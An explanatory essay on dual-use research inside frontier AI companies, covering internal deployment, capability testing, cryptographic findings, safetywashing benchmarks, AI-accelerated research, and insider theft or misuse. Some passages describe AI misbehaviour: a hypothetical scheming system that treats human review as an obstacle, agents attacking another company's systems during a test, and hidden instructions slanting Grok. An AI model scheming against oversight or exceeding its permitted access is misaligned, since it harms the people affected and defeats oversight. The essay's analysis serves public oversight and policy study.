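# Dual-Use Research Inside AI Companies and Why Outsiders Study It

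## Research inside AI companies and the meanings of "dual-use"

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The companies that build the most capable AI models do a lot of it, mostly out of public view. Their staff measure whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, look for ways to keep models under control, and use the models to speed up their own work. Outsiders study this research because its results could harm as well as protect them, and because for weeks or months at a time only the companies' staff have seen the models.

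A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI. Few exist, partly because of the cost. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Internal research is research such a company does on or with its own models, published or not, whether it concerns capabilities, safety or security.

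### What the research teams do

Some teams train more capable models. According to Bengio and colleagues, this work starts with pre-training, in which a developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Models that compute for longer write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which companies often hide from outside users.

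Other teams study what training has produced. Alignment researchers ask whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes both kinds of work. A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The company's alignment staff reviewed the model's behaviour during training and in trial use by employees, and ran automated audits of it. They also used interpretability methods to look for internal signs that the model was registering a situation as a test when its written reasoning did not mention one.

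Other teams, often called red teams, test models for dangerous abilities. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biology experts probe the model and ran trials to measure how much it helps people with a virology protocol. Its red team gave the model computer-security tasks, including one involving the Firefox browser. Security staff protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Safeguards staff build classifiers, which are filters that detect risky requests and block or divert them. These jobs overlap, because building a good filter requires knowing what the model can do without it.

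### From training run to release

Anthropic has published more dates for Mythos Preview than developers usually give, which makes it a convenient model to follow.

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, "snapshots". Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it uses in some of its tests for dangerous abilities. The results in Anthropic's system cards come from the final snapshot unless the card states otherwise, so readers learn little about the earlier ones. Outsiders have usually not seen the model at all up to this point.

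Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, for the first time, before letting staff use the model widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Employees got an early version on 24 February 2026. A developer's use of a model for its own work is called internal deployment, and it is the step outsiders see least. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it found problems in its safety processes after it began using the model internally.

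Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for risks such as cyberattack, loss of human control and help with weapons. Anthropic decided against a general release. On 7 April, six weeks after employees got access, it published the card and offered the model, for security work only, to a limited set of partners that maintain important software.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 9 June, announced a successor, the first model of this class for general use. By then the company's staff had been working with such models for fifteen weeks. Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that the company had run internal evaluations, internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing before the launch. According to the two models' system card, Anthropic did most of the testing in-house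 but gave outside evaluators different iterations, with and without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, routes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split for the November versions. So even after a model is released, researchers without vetted access cannot study the abilities that matter most for a dual-use assessment.

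Even the outsiders with better access see a model only briefly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, includes a statement by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. METR had access for 10 business days and could see the model's reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Anthropic's own researchers and engineers had been using the model extensively in their daily work. The same card mentions two further models, "Model 1" and "Model 2", which the company has no plans to release.

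Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) anticipated models like those two in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They predicted that the most advanced systems would exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that a growing number might never leave. They define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that too narrow. They include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition seems more useful, since a model that writes a company's training code can corrupt that code whether or not the public can also use the model.

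Most of what companies publish on this subject appears in system cards and risk reports. At Anthropic, a system card discusses one new model and how it changes the latest risk assessment, while a risk report covers the overall danger from all the company's models and the company's precautions. Companies may redact confidential material from the public versions of risk reports. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic redacted many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

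### Three senses of "dual-use"

In its oldest sense, "dual-use" describes goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. A thermal camera can show where a house is leaking heat or where a soldier is hiding in the dark. Governments use this sense in export controls, which focus on the item and who receives it.

Biology policy added a narrower sense, "dual use research of concern". The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) separates this sense from the one used in export control, and states that its use of the term does not affect which export rules apply. It also distinguishes research "of concern" from dual-use research in general, which is legitimate research whose results people can use for good or harm. Almost any biology could fit that general description. The narrower category needs a threshold, which US officials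 have reworded several times.

The US Government's 2014 definition of dual-use research of concern, as quoted in the University of Pennsylvania's *Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences DURC*, covered life-sciences research whose results could be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat to areas such as public health, agriculture and the environment. The 2012 and 2014 rules applied to only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). In 2024 the government changed the wording to misapplication "with no, or only minor, modification" and widened the list of pathogens. The harm also had to be "reasonably anticipated", meaning that scientists with relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood.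 This excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The usual example is an experiment that makes an influenza virus spread more easily between mammals. The findings may help people prepare vaccines, but someone could also use them almost unchanged to cause an outbreak.

That policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential (PEPP)* records that one day earlier the White House ordered it to be revised or replaced within 120 days. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It replaces the category "dual use research of concern" with "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work that changes a biological agent, or the susceptibility of its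 hosts, in one of seven listed ways and could have significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may no longer fund such work.

The exemptions matter more to AI companies than the ban does. The US Government does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it involves designing novel biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. It strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal money. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. A company that tests its model's knowledge of virology may therefore be doing exactly the kind of research that the older definitions were meant to address, even though the current rules mostly don't apply to it.

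A third sense, which developed around AI itself, covers safety work that also makes models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to bring outputs into line with human preferences, which is an alignment aim. But a model that does what people ask is also a better product, and a better tool for whatever its user wants to do. This double effect can occur without anyone misapplying the research. The worry is that safety research may speed up the arrival of the systems it is supposed to make safe.

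### A hard case: testing whether a model can find software flaws

A frontier AI developer might test whether a new model can find security flaws in a large body of software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could do both without human help, in major operating systems and web browsers, and the company wrote of the "inherently dual-use nature" of these capabilities.

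In the export-control sense, "dual-use" describes the model. A hospital's technicians can use it to repair their systems, and a military unit can use it to break into someone else's, so the practical problem is deciding who may have it. Anthropic responded to that problem by limiting the model's release to partners that defend important software.

The biology sense applies to what the team produces, and some outputs are easier to misuse than others. A working attack on a flaw that nobody has repaired is about as directly misusable as a research result can be. Once the flaw is repaired, the attack is much less useful against users who have installed the repair. A score, such as the share of test tasks the model solved, gives an attacker very little beyond the knowledge that the ability exists. One project can produce all of these, so a rule that treated the whole project as "of concern" would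 also suppress the score, which outsiders need most.

The project also raises a different difficulty, as safety work that may add to capability. To measure a danger, the team builds tasks with a clear criterion of success. Developers need the same kind of task for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method they use for mathematics and code, according to Bengio and colleagues. If the training team uses the test, the next model gets better at finding flaws. There is no public evidence that this happened with Anthropic's security tests, but the general suspicion has some basis. In its statement in the card for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, METR thought it plausible that training had specifically optimised the company's models for tasks similar to one of METR's own tests, a contest in speeding up the training of a small language model.

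So limiting who can use the model helps with the export-control problem but does nothing about the company's own training team. Withholding attack code until someone has repaired the flaw addresses direct misuse, but leaves the model as capable as before. Developers also have to decide where ordinary use ends, and Anthropic's answer has changed quickly. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely. In June it released Fable 5 but diverted certain cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. By September, with Fable 5.1, it was letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities, though its filters still blocked other security requests, including some harmless ones.

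### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

Information asymmetry exists when one party knows things that another party needs for its decisions but cannot check. A developer that has used a model for months knows a great deal about it that a legislator, a customer or a rival's safety team must take on trust.

Several kinds of organisation try to narrow the gap, and people often confuse them. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its practices, then reports what it found. It may connect remotely for a few days, or it may be embedded, meaning that it works inside the company for a sustained period with access to staff, systems and records. In the most generous arrangements, it has employee-like access, close to what a member of the research staff has.

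An auditor compares what it finds with a standard, such as a law or the company's own published policy, and judges whether the company meets it. One organisation can both evaluate and audit, but a good evaluation does not replace an audit. METR, for example, collected evidence on Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, but said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's involvement therefore does not certify that the company kept its promises.

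A regulator is a public authority that can demand information and, depending on the law, punish a refusal, whereas evaluators and auditors generally come in because a company has invited them or a law requires it to. Some regulatory demands now cover internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues cite California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. They also cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in the development and oversight of other models. They point out that neither text specifies which facts about an internal deployment a developer must disclose.

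## Why research inside AI companies can harm as well as protect

The worry about research inside AI companies rests on four premises:

1. The strongest models exist first inside the companies that build them.
2. What a company does with such a model can affect people outside, even if it never releases the model.
3. The same research can produce both protective and harmful results.
4. The people who would suffer the harm have little say in whether and how the research goes ahead.

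If all four hold, a company that sincerely tries to protect people can still expose them to a danger they have not accepted and cannot see. That gives outsiders a reason to examine the research. It would justify stopping the research only if the harm also outweighed the protection, which may vary by project.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, gives an early and compact version of the argument. At the time, most companies' safety policies focused on testing models before public release. METR thought this approach suited products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars, toys and medical devices. A powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company. METR preferred to compare such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before anyone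 uses them.

### How well the premises hold up

A company has to train a model before it can release it, so the first premise is hard to dispute. The more important question is how long the gap between training and release lasts. In older examples collected by Stix and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues predicted that more models would never be released, because a model that can do the work of scarce AI researchers may be worth more inside the company than on sale, and selling it also gives competitors a useful tool. So far, commercial pressure has kept companies releasing new models. But the premise only requires some gap, and a few months matter more when models are improving quickly.

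The pathogen comparison makes the second premise look simpler than it is. An escaped virus can spread by itself, while a model generally needs a route out, such as a thief, a malicious employee or a network connection. Such routes exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, treats that incident as a serious warning but grants that it hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. Internal work can therefore affect outsiders, but the gravest effects people fear have not happened.

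Whether a discovery protects or harms depends largely on who has it first and how long defenders need to act on it. A software company can often repair a flaw quickly, but replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years. So the third premise is true of much security research, but the balance between protection and harm varies greatly between projects.

On the fourth premise, METR objected that companies were putting people at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". The claim about consent is open to dispute, since elected governments act for the public and have begun to regulate internal deployment, but the claim about knowledge is stronger. METR gave the example of an image model without safeguards that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People can treat pictures with suspicion only if they know that such a model exists. Still, METR did not conclude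 that companies should publish everything, because it accepted that transparency sometimes reduces security and that keeping a model's abilities secret offers some protection.

### Testing can produce dangerous knowledge

Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi networks, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. A weakness in it affects even people who have never used an AI model.

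On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

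The public had already heard about the discoveries three days earlier, through rather confusing announcements. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a joint statement by the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The three bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, and the news agency Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. They may not conflict, since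 a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers could not tell which description to act on.

Anthropic had published a different set of findings on 30 November, which added to the confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes these as theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum algorithms. They are unrelated to the undisclosed discoveries, which do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Johnson also reports that, with little public information available, rumours spread that someone had broken RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, two very widely used methods, and that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.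 Neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the weaknesses break the affected methods or only make them somewhat less secure than people thought.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The quantum attack Anthropic published in November would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions", according to Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). So Anthropic has published results except when they exposed working systems. That is a sensible rule, but it relies on the company to judge correctly which results do.

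Withholding the methods also makes the findings harder to check. On the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained how people can verify such results. If an attack fully breaks a scheme, the discoverer can release code for anyone to run. If it only reduces the work needed to break a scheme, a computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what it appears to mean. People outside the small group with access cannot run the code or examine a proof for the December findings.

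The obvious objection is that defenders need this knowledge before attackers have it. The two companies argued that testing shows them what a model can do before they release it, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, supports withholding details while people assess a discovery and prepare. She opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on it. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), Green pointed out that the world is already replacing its older public-key methods, so this is a good time to learn which of the new ones can withstand attack.

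The objection seems right about the research itself. The weaknesses existed before any model found them, and a hostile government with a strong enough model might find them too. Defenders can also act on the warning without knowing the algorithm, by moving to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI are doing so, and have brought their own deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. But an organisation that cannot replace everything at once still has to guess what to replace first. And because the companies have kept the discovery dates secret, outsiders cannot work out how long the companies knew before the public got a warning. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the findings in an attack, but someone might steal or rediscover them before defenders finish the slow work of replacement.

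The same race is under way with ordinary software flaws, and some of the companies urging defenders to hurry are also building the models that make the work urgent. In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

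### Safety research can be hard to separate from capability research

A company may also do harm through research that produces no dangerous finding, if work done in the name of safety mainly makes models more capable. In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried to measure how far safety and capability overlap. They asked whether a model's general ability could predict its score on a safety benchmark (a standard test of some safety property).

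They began with a table of scores, B, with one row for each model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they found the weighted combination of columns along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score is its position on that combination:

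capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single capability score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks for the 26 chat models they studied. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is exactly reversed. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

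| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions, for research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding bias in ambiguous situations | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
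| Resisting human-written prompts meant to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers called "safetywashing". One of their examples is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of the calibration error alone had a correlation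 of only 20.1%.

People sometimes overestimate how much this evidence shows. Ren and colleagues showed that more capable models do better on many safety tests. They did not show the reverse, that safety research makes models more capable. Incentives link the two, because if a safety team's target is a score that rises with general ability, the easiest way to hit it may be to improve general ability. The study also left out some kinds of safety work, including transparency and the detection of hidden triggers in models, because these had no well-established benchmarks. A low correlation with capability shows only that a benchmark differs from a capability test, not that it is a good benchmark.

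Later studies have found a similar mixture. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. This fits Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between tests of what a model knows about ethics, where scores correlated with capability, and tests of how it tends to behave, where they did not.

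In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks for agents, which are models that act with tools, by comparing models' scores on knowledge tests with three other results. More knowledgeable models completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.60). They did slightly worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), though the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers added more models. Knowledge initially had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). The safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in different orders. On one of them, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

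The broadest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests labelled as measuring ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests carrying the same label, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour that correlation was negative. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and of whether it refuses harmless ones, did measure something distinct, and models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. One accuracy test, often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new commercial model, behaved more like a test of reasoning. So the problem that Ren and colleagues described in 2024 remains, and it affects evidence that companies still publish.

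The potential for harm is not a good reason for companies to do less safety research. Ren and colleagues found that models' capabilities rose closely with the computing power used to train them, and that more capable models had more hazardous knowledge. A company that stopped studying safety but kept training bigger models would therefore still produce models with more knowledge about weapons, and nobody would be working on how to suppress it, which could lead to deaths. But calling a project "safety" research does not determine what it does, so outsiders should ask how a reported score changes as models get more capable. Ren and colleagues recommended including that figure with every new safety test.

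### Models can speed up the building of their successors

Some internal research is openly meant to make models more capable. Companies use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next model. If the next model is better at these tasks, it can speed up development of the one after it. Stix and colleagues described this loop in April 2025 and tried to convey its scale.

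Their calculation concerns algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. They started from an estimate that efficiency triples each year, growing by a factor of 3ᵗ after t years. They then supposed that a company's internal AI system raised this to ninefold a year. A year's progress at the old rate would then take half a year, because 9ᵗ = 3 when t = ½.

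This is a doubling of the rate of progress, not the tripling Stix and colleagues describe, because a year's work now takes six months. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, with a year's progress taking four months. More importantly, the calculation uses a fixed speed-up, so it leaves out the loop in which each new system would speed up research more than the last. Whether that happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on how much research must wait for computing power rather than for researchers. The calculation illustrates what a modest acceleration could do, but it isn't a forecast that one will happen.

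Stix and colleagues worried that faster research, though not harmful in itself, would weaken oversight. A company that replaces its internal system every few months has less time to test each one before relying on it. Outsiders have even less to go on, because software improvements do not require a visible new data centre. A system might also hide goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call scheming, while it helps to train its successors. Stix and colleagues described a hypothetical system that is told to improve AI research and comes to treat human review as an obstacle. Its developers unknowingly reward it each time it finds a way around a rule. Researchers had by then seen clumsy forms of scheming in controlled experiments, but nothing on this scale.

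The acceleration has since begun. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly as those in the July incident could take over computers across the whole internet. His forecast deserves some weight because he sees the internal evidence and his company profits from faster models. But he was also asking governments to hold competitors to a commitment his own company had made, and the public can't examine most of the evidence, including the measurements that Anthropic redacted from its August risk report.

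Slowing down can also do harm, and Amodei argues this more forcefully than most critics of the industry do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying useful research could lead to more such deaths. Faster research would benefit safety as well as capabilities, since companies also expect to hand much of their safety research to AI. Amodei proposes slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can catch up. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now argues that an extra year or two would be well spent.

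The disagreement is therefore more about whether people can still check each model before it helps build the next than about whether faster AI research has benefits. Nobody outside the companies has enough information to know whether such checks are still possible.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

A model can also do harm if the wrong person gets hold of it. METR pointed out that testing a model before release does little about theft, since someone could steal it before then. A company that sees a problem can withdraw a public model or stop its staff from using an internal one. But someone may steal the weights as long as they exist, so METR regarded training a model as harder to reverse than using it.

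Stix and colleagues name foreign governments, terrorist groups and competitors as the likely thieves of a company's AI model. A thief might copy the weights, or break into the company's systems and run the model there. Internal versions without safeguards may be especially attractive. An employee with the right access could also tamper with the training data so that later models stay loyal to that person.

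METR was also concerned about a few people inside a company using a very powerful model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. Stix and colleagues develop this into a scenario about political power. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may plan from the start to use it for their own ends, or begin with something harmless and drift into it. A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or talk. If AI systems can do those people's work, a small group needs fewer accomplices and leaves fewer traces. Stix and colleagues also consider a slower scenario in which nobody plots, but a government comes to depend on one company's AI for its most important operations and power gradually passes to whoever controls the system.

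Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the second half of each requires models far more capable than those of 2025. The closest thing to a real example in their paper is minor. According to press reports, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, the company's model Grok 3 at one point had hidden instructions to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A short text was enough to tilt the model's answers in favour of the company's owner. But Grok 3 was a public product, so outsiders could question it and journalists could write about it, which isn't possible with a model that only a few employees can use.

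The case for security and basic checks is strong even if the chance of a coup is very small, because the same measures also protect against ordinary theft and misconduct. Laboratories likewise lock up dangerous pathogens before any have been stolen. But because no such coup has happened, past experience offers little help in estimating its probability, and a sufficiently frightening story can be made to justify almost any precaution. More drastic steps, such as halting a line of research, therefore need better evidence than these scenarios provide.

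The remedies can also conflict. Limiting a model to a small team leaves fewer people who could steal it, but also fewer who could notice a colleague misusing it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of restricted access. The December cryptography findings raise the same problem, because the companies responded by letting fewer people see them. METR's proposals are meant to reduce both dangers. It wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, secure the weights before training anything stronger, and monitor internal use. It also asked for much stronger whistleblower protections, so that an employee who sees a colleague or an executive abusing a model can safely tell someone outside.

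## Who studies AI companies, and how the same knowledge can be misused

An employee who takes a concern outside the company needs to find someone who can act on it. Many people want to know what happens inside AI companies for different reasons, and some would use the knowledge to do harm.

Some people study AI companies to protect the public, while others have narrower interests. Those who want to protect the public often compare AI with older industries. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper on large language models, that nobody could keep aircraft or medicines safe without reliable information about them. They thought outsiders needed to know what a model can do, whether it behaves as its developer and users intend, and how it affects the world.

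| Observer | What they want to know | What they use it to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whether the company finds and controls serious risks | Whether to demand changes, restrict a model or write new rules |
| Safety evaluators | What a model can do and whether the safeguards work | Whether to warn the company, a government or the public |
| Forecasters | How fast models are improving, and why | How soon to tell people to prepare |
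| Academic researchers | Whether the company's results hold up, and what explains them | What to study and which claims to trust |
| Investors | Whether the company's lead and revenue will last | Whether to buy or sell |
| Insurers | How likely an expensive accident or lawsuit is | Whether to offer cover, and at what price |
| Journalists | Whether the company's conduct matches its public statements | What to publish |
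| People considering a job there | How the company treats staff who raise concerns | Whether to accept |
| Rival companies | Which methods work and what is coming next | Where to spend money and computing power |
| Foreign intelligence services | How far ahead the company is and how to get its technology | What to steal and what to build at home |

Some of these observers have more influence than they may realise. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. A company that wants the best applicants therefore has a commercial reason to be open. Investors have a more self-interested reason to study AI companies, since learning early that a technology has become feasible can let them make money by trading before the market finds out.

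Forecasters and rival companies both want to know how quickly a company's models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI doing the research. A forecaster might use this information to warn governments, but it could also lead a rival to decide that it must go faster.

### A forecast that depended on one company's records

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported that the group's forecast timelines had shortened only slightly. The forecasters had been relying on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that models can complete, but it was unclear what length would show that a company no longer needed human programmers. They now preferred coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

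An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they tracked uplift minus 1 and estimated how long this excess takes to double. For example, if uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 over some period, the excess doubles from 0.5 to 1, and another period of the same length would bring uplift to 3. The method needs information from inside the companies because outsiders cannot watch the engineers work.

METR published better information on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent 11 weeks on the question, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team studied test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about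 twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their figure is close to what one gets by treating the doubling as a product of several causes and assigning AI 80% of it on a logarithmic scale:

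speed-up due to AI ≈ 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

This refers to the overall pace of progress. Making employees 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less than that, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

The group's main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. After the update, every member of the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

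Lifland and colleagues estimated a date from the new evidence in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending employees' own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. A graph from Anthropic, showing how much of its research work AI had automated, pointed to late 2027. They also ran their existing forecasting model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date was then February 2027. It moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because that ruled out many of the fastest-growing histories.

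That last method, keeping only the histories that match what was observed, makes sense if the forecasting model is basically right and events took an unusual course. But the model may be wrong, since its estimated chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation for the mismatch but could not reach a strong conclusion. They had published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main result.

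The estimate they started from is also uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's figure for the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. If AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, an overall figure of 1.4 implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3, and a figure of 1.1 implies less than 1.1. METR's estimate and the automation graph both concern Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two companies' records would be. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which a good deal of research lacks.

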